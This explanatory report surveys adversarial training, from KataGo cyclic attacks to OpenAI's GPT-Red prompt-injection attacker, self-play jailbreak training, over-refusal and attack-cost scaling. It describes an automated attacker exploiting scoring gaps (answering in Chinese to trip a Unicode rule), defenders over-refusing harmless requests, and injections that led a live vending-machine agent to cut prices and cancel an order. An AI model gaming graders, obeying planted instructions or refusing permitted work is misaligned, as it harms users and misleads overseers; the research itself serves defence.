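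The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly whenever the defender had 16 or more visits. The ninth attacker trained for longer and beat every defender, including the three that had seemed strong. If the team had stopped after the eighth round, it might have concluded that the defence was nearly complete. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the three weak attackers had become stuck refining a mediocre strategy.

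The final defender never trained against the ninth attacker, which won 59% of their games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training the ninth attacker, including all the attackers it was built on, took 26% as much computation as training the defender. All nine attackers used rings. The second put a very large group inside the ring, the fourth to sixth used small groups at the edge of their own territory, and the ninth tended to use a compact diamond. A person who knows how to beat one of these attackers would almost certainly beat them all, but the defender had to learn to beat each one separately.

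The defender also became slightly weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, its final version lost 66% of games to the 2022 version it started from, although it remained far stronger than any human. The adversarial games may not be the only cause, since the team had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual training to keep the experiment simple.

### Fresh attackers against the final defender

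The ninth attacker built on the eight before it. Someone attacking a finished product would usually have only the final version, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate defenders.

The first fresh attacker started from the same early stage as the gift attacker. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the defender's computation. Although nothing in its starting point involved rings, it learned a cyclic attack. It led the defender to build a ring held together by a normally safe pattern, then threatened to cut the pattern in one place. The defender protected that spot and lost the whole ring on the next move. The second fresh attacker started from the original cyclic attacker and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

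Both attackers used 600 visits per move, so they might have won only because they looked further ahead than the defender. To check this, the team reduced the attackers' visits to 64. The two fresh attackers and the gift attacker still won between 55% and 91% of games against defenders with 512 visits.

Giving the defender more search made a much bigger difference. The table compares the main attackers when the defender had 4,096 visits. Training is measured in GPU-days (one day's work by one V100 chip) and includes the training of the earlier attackers that each one was built on.

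| Defender | Attacker | Attacker's training | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 2,223 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, with further training | 4,476 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, oblong ring | 3,671 | 75% |
| Final defender | Ninth attacker | 7,337 | 59% |
| Final defender | Fresh, from early stage | 1,401 | 4% |
| Final defender | Fresh, from original cyclic attacker | 2,434 | 5% |

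The pessimistic reading is that the training failed to teach the defender one simple idea. Every defended version still lost most of its games to some attacker at 4,096 visits, through mistakes that amateurs would avoid. Even after nine rounds of defence, the fresh attacker from the early stage needed only about 500 GPU-days to win more than 60% of games at 256 visits, less training than the original attacker had needed to beat undefended KataGo.

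More favourably, *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on undefended KataGo, and the table supports this at high search. No later attacker matched the original's 97%, even with two or three times as much training in total, and the two fresh attackers almost never won at 4,096 visits. A deeper search may often catch the defender's remaining mistakes in time.

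The evidence for this reading has two weaknesses. First, the training totals overstate the compute needed by an attacker that can start from an existing one, since the attacker with the oblong ring needed only 293 GPU-days beyond its starting point. Second, both fresh attackers had stopped improving at high search, but the original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked there. The ninth attacker proves that such a strategy exists against the final defender. The nine rounds seem to have made it harder to find for an attacker that starts without the intermediate versions, but nobody has measured how much harder.

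### A different kind of network

Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, so the fault might have come from something the programs shared. An obvious candidate was the convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points, layer by layer, until it covers the whole board. Such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and the rule might fail when a large group curves back on itself. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

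Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go entirely through self-play. With 65,536 visits per move, it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic attacker had never played the transformer before, but still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits. After 409 GPU-days of further training, the attacker won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged a ring built by hand on an 11-by-11 board, where the two sides of a ring are never far apart. The vulnerability therefore can't come from convolution alone, though a much deeper transformer might do better.

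A mixture of the two designs gave better results on an easier test. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers with a purely convolutional network of the same depth. Both learned from a million games between strong human players. The test used 24 openings that already contained rings, each played 30 times against the original cyclic attacker. The attack succeeded against the convolutional network in 70.4% of games and against the mixed network in 23.9%.

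Because the two networks were trained on the same games, the difference is good evidence that design affects how well a network recognises rings. It is weaker evidence of robustness, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost very few games to the original attacker until they trained that attacker against it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports much stronger play from the new networks but gives no results against cyclic attacks. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu discusses circular groups as among the things Go programs still struggle with.

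### Widening the set of opponents

With convolution ruled out as the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If neither side detects that a ring is in danger, neither will try to capture it, so the games contain few examples to learn from. The network can then learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly every game it plays but fails badly on rings. This would explain why strength in ordinary play gave so little protection. Both the transformer and the convolutional network that the team trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the cyclic attack as they improved.

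Adding one attacker at a time provides only some of the missing examples. Attackers in Go are also prone to mode collapse. For example, the cyclic attacker trained against the December 2023 version made nearly the same shape inside every ring. Tseng and colleagues think training on enough different attacks might work, but producing those attacks was the bottleneck. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, compared with 282 for the defenders.

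League training is one way to provide more variety. DeepMind used it for AlphaStar, a program that in 2019 reached the top human rank in the video game StarCraft II. The league kept frozen copies of past players as opponents and trained three kinds of player together. The main agents had to perform well against everyone, and they played more often against past opponents they were losing to. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. League exploiters looked for strategies that could beat the league as a whole.

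The nine-round experiment had something like a single main agent and a single main exploiter, taking turns. AlphaStar's league ran several searches for weaknesses at once and periodically returned its exploiters to an earlier starting point, so they didn't spend all their time refining the same trick. The Go results suggest that this could help, because the gift attack and the attack on the normally safe pattern both came from attackers that started at an early stage. But neither worked well at high search, whereas the ninth attacker, which had a long line of predecessors, did. A league for Go would probably need both attackers that start early and attackers that build on many predecessors.

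Tseng and colleagues see promise in methods that maintain a population of strategies, but they did not test any. These methods include general versions of double oracle that use trained networks instead of exact best replies. Training many attackers would add to the part of the process that already took the most compute.

It may be possible to find a program's weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for game situations in which an existing program plays badly, without training an opponent. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps a collection of different solutions rather than only the best one. The same work describes MAESTRO, which trains an agent against different opponents in different game environments, choosing each opponent and environment together.

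## Training language models against automated attackers

Tseng and colleagues used about 18 times as much computation on their Go attackers as on their defenders. OpenAI has since trained GPT-Red, an attacker that targets language models, with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The model resists GPT-Red far better than earlier models did, but it scores almost no better than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark from outside the company.

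### From separate rounds to self-play

In the first automated loops for language models, the two sides took turns, as in the Go experiment. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used one language model to write prompts meant to draw unsafe answers from another, the target. The target trained on safe answers to those prompts, and the attacker trained on the prompts that had worked. After four rounds, the target's rate of unsafe answers on adversarial test prompts had fallen by up to 84.7%, and it was about as helpful as before on ordinary prompts. The target had started with little safety training, so large gains were easier to achieve than they would be in a current product.

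Self-play updates the attacker and the defender while they compete. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) developed a version called Self-RedTeam, in which a single model alternates between writing jailbreaks and answering them. If the two roles reached equilibrium in this zero-sum game, the defender would answer every prompt safely, but training doesn't guarantee equilibrium.

Google DeepMind instead ran a set of automated attackers continuously against successive versions of Gemini 2.5. The restarted search showed that the adversarial training helped much less with the calendar tool, which it had not covered, than with the email tool.

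Wallace and colleagues think earlier systems of this kind were too small. The attackers in those systems either followed written instructions without being trained, or were trained on narrow goals in a few settings. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-Red more tasks, more defenders and more attempts at each attack.

### GPT-Red's training loop

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5. It has a terminal for writing files and programs, and a tool that inserts a draft attack into the defender's task, runs the defender and returns a record of what happened, so it can revise an attack many times before submitting it. In a separate experiment with an untrained attacker, revising attacks in response to feedback worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

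Most of the tasks come from the collection OpenAI uses to improve its models' ordinary abilities, such as web research, email, coding and work with images. Under the threat model, GPT-Red can change a single tool response or a few unimportant files, such as one search result or a downloaded market report, but it can't edit the user's instruction files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. In some tasks it also sees the defender's full record and the probability of each token, which an outside attacker would rarely have.

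Each pass through the loop has seven steps.

1. The training program picks a task, its files and one defender from a pool.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text, and gives the attacker a goal, such as leaking private data or deleting a folder.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits one. The program discards the trial runs.
4. Automatic checks test whether the attack obeys the threat model. If it doesn't, its reward is 0.
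5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The program calculates a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender.

For an injection in an email or web page, GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack is valid and the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender succeeds only if it ignores the injection and finishes the user's task. If it resists the attack but abandons the task, both sides fail, so the defender can't succeed by refusing to do anything.

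The loop also covers direct prompt injection, in which the user tries to override instructions from the company that set up the assistant. A program can often check these cases exactly, for example by looking for a secret number in the reply, and one side usually succeeds when the other fails. For jailbreaks, a language model grades how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker trains to raise that grade and the defender to lower it.

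Without the checks in step 4, GPT-Red could earn rewards for attacks that no outsider could carry out, such as changing how the search tool works. In the jailbreak tasks, it could earn them by pasting in harmful text and asking for a translation, which would give a real user nothing new. OpenAI rejects both, along with jailbreaks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

Attackers still found gaps in the scoring. In one task, the defender was told never to use Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe such ambiguous cases as common tricks. These cases are the automated version of the wrong labels that human attackers produce, and a defender trained on enough of them might learn to avoid answering in Chinese.

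### Why one defender was not enough

In early runs with one defender, the attacker often underwent mode collapse and used only a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that adding defenders with different strengths made the attacker vary its approach. Suppose a trick works 80% of the time against one defender and 10% of the time against each of eight others. Its average success rate across all nine is about 18%, so an attacker can do much better by probing each defender and choosing an attack to suit it.

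Wallace and colleagues checked whether this happened by training an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replaying the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. Many of these attacks failed against the other defenders, which is good evidence that the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks. The team published no measure of variety for the runs with one defender, so the only evidence for that half of the comparison is the team's own description.

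A controlled experiment tested whether the attacker needs to learn. Researchers trained a small model from the GPT-5 series to resist direct injections from one of three attackers: a fixed language model with written instructions, a fixed model that could also query the defender, or an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and finished with the highest robustness on held-out tests.

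OpenAI published this result as a graph without exact figures. The tests may also have favoured self-play, because four of the six collections of attacks came entirely from attackers that OpenAI had trained, and such attacks were more familiar to a defender that had practised against a trained attacker. Even so, this experiment is the best evidence for the method, because it changed the attacker and kept the type of defender and the tasks the same.

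During self-play, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dropped as the defender learned to resist a trick, then recovered as the attacker found another. Two findings suggest that the players were making real progress and not just cycling through the same strategies, which would also produce this pattern. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly all versions of the defender, and the defender's score on held-out tests rose fairly steadily. By contrast, attackers trained against a fixed defender became good mainly at beating that defender, and their attacks were more repetitive.

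### GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

The finished GPT-Red could break OpenAI's earlier models in nearly every setting. For one test, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public competition in late 2025 in which people planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers.

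Part of that lead comes from being able to query the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it had to write an attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find new kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

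OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had already finished its own training, against models up to GPT-5.5, so the two never trained against each other. GPT-Red or its predecessors also supplied most of the tests.

| Test | Source of the attacks | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, and tasks absent from training | GPT-Red | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
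| New attacks in the competition's scenarios | GPT-Red, with access to the model | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Direct prompt injections | GPT-Red | About 0.05% succeeded |
| Text that imitates the model's own reasoning | An earlier attacker trained by OpenAI | Resisted 95.9% |
| Saved attacks from the competition | People | None succeeded, after correction of a scoring error |

The tests behind the first row were deliberately hard. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept one collection of tasks from each area, and all of agentic coding, out of training. Scores above 50% show that the training carried over to unfamiliar tasks and stronger attacks, but on the worst set nearly half of the attacks may still have worked. Some of these failures come from scoring errors, which can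 prevent any model from reaching 100%.

The largest improvement was against injections that look like the model's own reasoning. A model may treat such text as a conclusion it has already reached and act on it. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had found this weakness, which gave OpenAI time to train later models against it. The result shows that training can thoroughly repair a known weakness, much as KataGo's developer quickly repaired the ones he knew about.

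Besides exposure to GPT-Red, several generations of new data, training methods and general improvements also separate GPT-5.6 from GPT-5.1, and the models in between had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from that training.

The competition scenarios come closest to a test with an unfamiliar attacker. The tasks were new, GPT-Red could adapt each attack to GPT-5.6, and OpenAI switched off the other safeguards that protect its products. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the Go experiment, defenders that nearly always beat a familiar attacker lost many games after that attacker trained further. Wallace and colleagues do not report training GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6.

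### Results on an outside benchmark

The security firm Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions, has a benchmark that doesn't depend on GPT-Red. Anthropic used it to compare its models with competitors' models in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results, in which attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models.

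OpenAI's and Gray Swan's tests rank the GPT-5.6 models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test of indirect injections, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on the cheaper Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the cheapest. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Sol was the most robust of the three.

The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack better than attacks in general. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the benchmark shows only that training against GPT-Red added little to performance on that test, not that the whole approach failed. The test settings may also have affected the result, and the comparison comes from a competitor, although Gray Swan built the benchmark.

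OpenAI's next flagship model did much better. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a larger version of the GPT-Red training and includes results from another Gray Swan test, which used 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier that year.

| Model | OpenAI's own test, per attempt | Gray Swan, 15 attempts, from Anthropic | Gray Swan, 15 attempts, from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
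| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | – | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 2.0% | – |

From Sol to Astra, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's test and by a factor of three in Gray Swan's. The two tests count success differently, so these factors are only roughly comparable, but the gain was again larger against the attacker used in training. The threefold improvement against attacks from elsewhere is still substantial, though it can't all be credited to adversarial training, because Astra is a new generation of model and Gray Swan tested a version with additional safeguards. Sol's two scores differ by seven points, so Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% probably come from tests of different difficulty.

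OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks from attackers that had supplied no training data. Some of these attackers talked with the model and changed their approach after each answer. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models and calls this "promising evidence of robustness generalization", since the attackers were quite different from the ones used in training.

In Anthropic's earlier results, attack success depended heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. In a narrow coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat's account of its February 2026 system card. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

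The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan test, a strong attack broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, more than 99% of attacks would succeed within 100 attempts. The observed 63% suggests that the model was easy to break in some scenarios and resisted repeated attempts in others. An average rate per attempt hides this difference, which matters when an attacker can choose the scenario.

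The evidence on recent Gemini models is more limited. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page on a benchmark-score site, lists an attack success rate of 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026, compared with 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The page includes few details about the test methods.

### Small models before and after training

Academic researchers can measure the effect of training more directly, because they can test the same small model before and after. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, which trains one model to write jailbreaks and another to resist them. Like RL-Hammer and PISmith, it compares rewards within a group of attempts. Training switches between the attacker and defender every ten steps, and the defender is also trained to give helpful answers to harmless requests.

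If both sides start without practice, the defender soon dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. When nearly every attack fails, neither side learns much. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first. On WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, attacks succeeded on average 21.8% of the time against defenders trained this way, compared with 32.1% against defenders trained without the attacker's head start. Each average covers only three runs, and results varied widely across the runs without the head start.

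The following table compares defenders trained from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame is a 2025 system that also trains two separate models. The first four numeric columns show attack success rates on public collections of harmful prompts, and the last two show the share of harmless requests that the defender answered.

| Defender | HarmBench | Wild-Jailbreak | DAN | WildGuard-Test | Harmless, Wild-Jailbreak | Harmless, XSTest |
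|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The AdvGRPO defenders improved on all four collections, none of which the AdvGRPO attacker had written, so their training carried over to unseen attacks. The relative improvement was smallest on DAN, a set of prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect mode collapse, since their attacker had come to frame its requests in a narrow range of ways. Two methods for encouraging more varied wording did not fix this. The team suggests rewarding new strategies instead, as PIPETTE-Red does.

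These are all fixed collections, so they can't show how the defenders would cope with an attacker that adapts to them. An attacker from the team's separate experiment would have been suitable for that test. It could continue the conversation for up to five turns, and it succeeded on about 90% of test requests against GPT-4.1 and on 82% to 93% against three models it had not encountered before. The AdvGRPO defenders in the table had trained only against single-message attacks.

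*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model that learns to judge the answers. In a long training run, the other two models may learn to exploit a fixed judge's mistakes. The new judge trains on the majority verdicts of several other models. The attacker loses reward when a prompt resembles its earlier successes in wording or meaning, and it has to work against several defenders at once.

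After ten rounds of training, attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender succeeded 4.6% of the time on the public benchmark JailbreakBench, down from 31.5%, and 4.4% of the time on another, AIR-Bench, down from 13.9%. The attacker also improved, with its success rate against Qwen3-8B rising from 21.8% to 67.8% over 16 rounds. But Tan and colleagues tested the attacker on models that were not part of the training, and the defenders on public benchmarks, so neither result shows how well the finished defender would resist a newly trained attacker.

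Models can achieve low attack success rates on fixed benchmarks without an attacker in the training loop. Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, trained two small models on a format that labels all text as instructions or data, using markers that ordinary text can't reproduce. The training data included 130,000 examples with planted instructions that the models were meant to ignore. On two public benchmarks, attack success rates fell from 53–100% to 0.02–5.6%. Part of the protection comes from the format. Showing what AdvGRPO and TriPlay-RL gain from also training an attacker therefore requires tests against new, adaptive attackers.

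### Over-refusal

Some of the robustness in these results may come from over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest tests for this with harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process.

AdvGame had the lowest attack success rates in the table, but the share of XSTest requests it refused rose from 4.4% to 18.8%. Self-RedTeam refused almost as many but gained very little protection on three of the four collections. The AdvGRPO defender trained against the larger attacker was safer than the one trained against the smaller attacker, but it refused 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, compared with 4.4% for the other defender and 0.8% before training. The stronger attacker apparently made the defender more cautious in general and better at spotting attacks.

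TriPlay-RL tries to prevent over-refusal through its rewards. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for an answer that is both safe and helpful, so refusing everything earns nothing. The defender's scores on reasoning and coding tests hardly changed, but those tests do not contain harmless requests that look dangerous, so they would not reveal most over-refusal.

Similarly, an agent that has learned to ignore every instruction in a document will fail when a user asks it to follow the steps in an attached one. GPT-Red's defenders lose reward when they don't finish the user's task, which discourages this behaviour if training includes enough tasks that require following a document's instructions. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities were unaffected and that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests, but they give no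 over-refusal rates. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones.

Safety training that makes a model better at refusing malicious requests can also make it refuse more legitimate ones. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests to its coding assistant, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

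## How attack costs grow with spending on defence

An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how much the attacker can spend. Suppose an attack on one assistant works 1% of the time and costs a cent per attempt, while an attack on another works 20% of the time and costs $10 per attempt. If attempts are independent, the attacker needs an average of 100 attempts to break the first assistant and five to break the second. A successful attack therefore costs $1 on average against the first and $50 against the second, even though the first has the lower success rate.

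Another way to define robustness is therefore as the cost of a successful attack. Suppose an attacker pays F to find a method, each attempt with it costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the method goes on to produce n successes. The average cost of a success is then

F/n + c/p.

Training can raise F by removing the methods that are easy to find, and c/p by making known methods less reliable. The defender also has to pay for this training, and may have to train strong attackers first, as happened in the Go experiment and with GPT-Red. Few researchers have measured how much more attackers have to spend as a result.

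### Minutes to find a failure

An early study by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, measured how much of people's time an attack took. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model that read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. They trained a second model, a classifier, to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Fictional injuries are harmless, but the team treated each one that got through as a catastrophe, to practise for systems in which a single failure would be catastrophic.

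The classifier first learned from about 166,000 examples based on fan fiction. Three rounds of adversarial training followed, each with a different kind of attack. In the first, contractors hand-wrote passages that described injuries but that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the team kept the versions that the classifier still scored as safe. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

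These rounds added about 18,900 training examples, but other workers judged only about a third of them to contain an injury. The paraphrases had the lowest share, at 21%, and many of them had got past the classifier because they were harmless.

Before adversarial training, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure by hand and 13 minutes with the tool. After all three rounds of training, they needed 44 and 26 minutes, about twice as long. The estimate for attacks by hand is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times the original time.

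The tool undid much of this gain. An attacker who worked by hand before the training and with the tool afterwards would have seen the time needed to find a failure rise only from 20 minutes to 26. The effort needed also depended on who was looking. Contractors mostly found borderline cases against the final classifier, such as a character whose father turns out to be in the afterlife, but members of the research team used the same tool to find passages with direct injuries.

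As a rough estimate, contractors working at the original speeds would have needed about 900 hours to write the confirmed examples in the first and third rounds. The training then added 13 to 24 minutes to the time an attacker needed to find each failure. Because the defender does this work only once, the attackers' total extra time would exceed the 900 hours after a few thousand failures.

The classifier made few mistakes on ordinary continuations, but adversarial training does not seem to be the reason. On a test with 2,447 injurious continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed two. Both used a very strict threshold that also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected story quality, because the story model could write another sentence. Passages that fooled the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests most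 of the remaining faults were there from the start, as in Go.

Redwood Research later added a note to its announcement of the project, calling the tone "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results". In a fuller assessment, the team wrote that the training had neither reduced the rate of random failures nor eliminated highly egregious ones. The team did not conclude that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in its own training process could explain the results. The classifier was small, with 304 million weights, and Ziegler and colleagues thought that many of its mistakes came from limited understanding of the text.

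### Attack and defence on the same graph

Measuring attack costs once before training and once after can't show how they would change with further spending on defence. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured costs in arithmetic operations, so they could vary the attacker's budget, the defender's budget and the size of the model. Their team included Tseng and Gleave, who had also worked on the Go experiments.

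They used two families of open models. Ten Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights once converted into classifiers, and the more modern Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Each classifier trained on 20,000 examples of one task. There were six tasks:

- recognising spam,
- telling positive film reviews from negative ones,
- choosing the more helpful of two conversations,
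- choosing the more harmless of two conversations,
- checking whether two passwords match, and
- deciding which of two words is longer.

The experiments also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests, but most of the evidence comes from the classifiers, where a program can check whether an attack worked.

The attacker could add a short string of text, usually meaningless, to the end of the input. Howe and colleagues tried three ways of finding the string. One picked tokens at random. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the strongest, used the model's gradients to choose replacement tokens, as projected gradient descent uses them to alter images. BEAST built the string one token at a time and needed only the model's outputs. An attack counted as a success if it made the classifier mislabel an input it had previously labelled correctly.

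Larger size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to break than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task.

The attacker's budget had a much more regular effect. If ρ is the attack success rate and κ the computation spent on each input, the results roughly followed

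ρ / (1 − ρ) = B κᵃ,

where B and a are constants for a given model and attack. The left side is the odds of success. Suppose a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 2% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 49. An attacker who spends 100 times as much multiplies the odds by 10, to 10 to 49, and succeeds about 17% of the time. Nothing about the model has changed between the two figures, so a developer who reports only the first has reported mainly on the size of the test.

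#### Running the rounds

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues altered 200 examples to attack the current model and added the results to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and the rest unaltered. From the fourth round on, 800 came from the pool, favouring recent attacks and those the model handled badly. The unaltered examples kept the model from forgetting its original task, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

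The team also lengthened the search over the rounds, from 8 GCG steps to 64, because a search of fixed length soon stopped finding failures. Larger models needed more compute per round, so the team trained them for fewer rounds, five for the largest Pythia model and 60 for the smallest.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. On the spam task, GCG could break Pythia models half the time with a millionth of the computation used for their original training. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training computation, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time.

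#### What the slope means

The main graph shows how much computation GCG needs to reach a 2% success rate, plotted against how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. Defence spending includes both the search for attacks and the training on them. Both axes are logarithmic, so a straight line on the graph means that

A = k Dˢ,

where A is the attack cost, D is the defence spending, k is a constant and s is the slope of the line. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence spending doubles the cost of an attack. At a slope of 0.5, the defender has to spend four times as much to force the attacker to spend twice as much. The next table works this out for three slopes.

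| Slope | Attack cost after 4 times the defence spending | Attack cost after 100 times the defence spending | Defence spending needed to make attacks 10 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 40 times | 18 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 for every model size. They plot the lines without giving exact slopes, so the 0.8 and 0.5 in the table are only illustrations. At any slope below 1, if the attacker and defender both double their spending, the attack success rate rises.

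The slope doesn't show which side spends more in total. In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk on the project's earlier results, Gleave (2024) reported that attack costs grew in proportion to defence spending, a slope of about 1, but that the defender had to spend orders of magnitude more than the attacker. The slope in the 2025 results is less favourable to the defender.

Comparing total costs makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because it sets a whole training run against an attack on one input. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who doesn't care which input fools the system will have to try about 50, so a success costs up to 50 times the amount on the graph. If a training run costs a million times as much as one attack, attackers will have spent as much as the defender after a million attempts. A large email service's spam filter might well face that many, but a small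 company's would not. These estimates apply only if the attacker has to search afresh for every input, as in the experiment. A string that fooled the filter on many emails would cost far less per email.

#### Whether larger models favour the defender

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given attack success rate, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall.

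On the graph, the lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, which means the same defence spending makes them more expensive to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually cost more to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model on the graph has about 12 billion weights and the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested.

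Some of the shift would happen even if larger models learned no faster. Suppose a new model costs ten times as much to run, for attacker and defender alike, but is equally robust after the same number of rounds. Both costs rise tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. Yet at a slope of 0.5, the new model's line will be about 3.2 times as high as the old one's at any given defence budget. For the defender to overtake the attacker, larger models have to keep needing fewer rounds, or become harder to attack for reasons other than their running cost. Howe and colleagues saw signs of both in Pythia, but the pattern was weaker in Qwen2.5.

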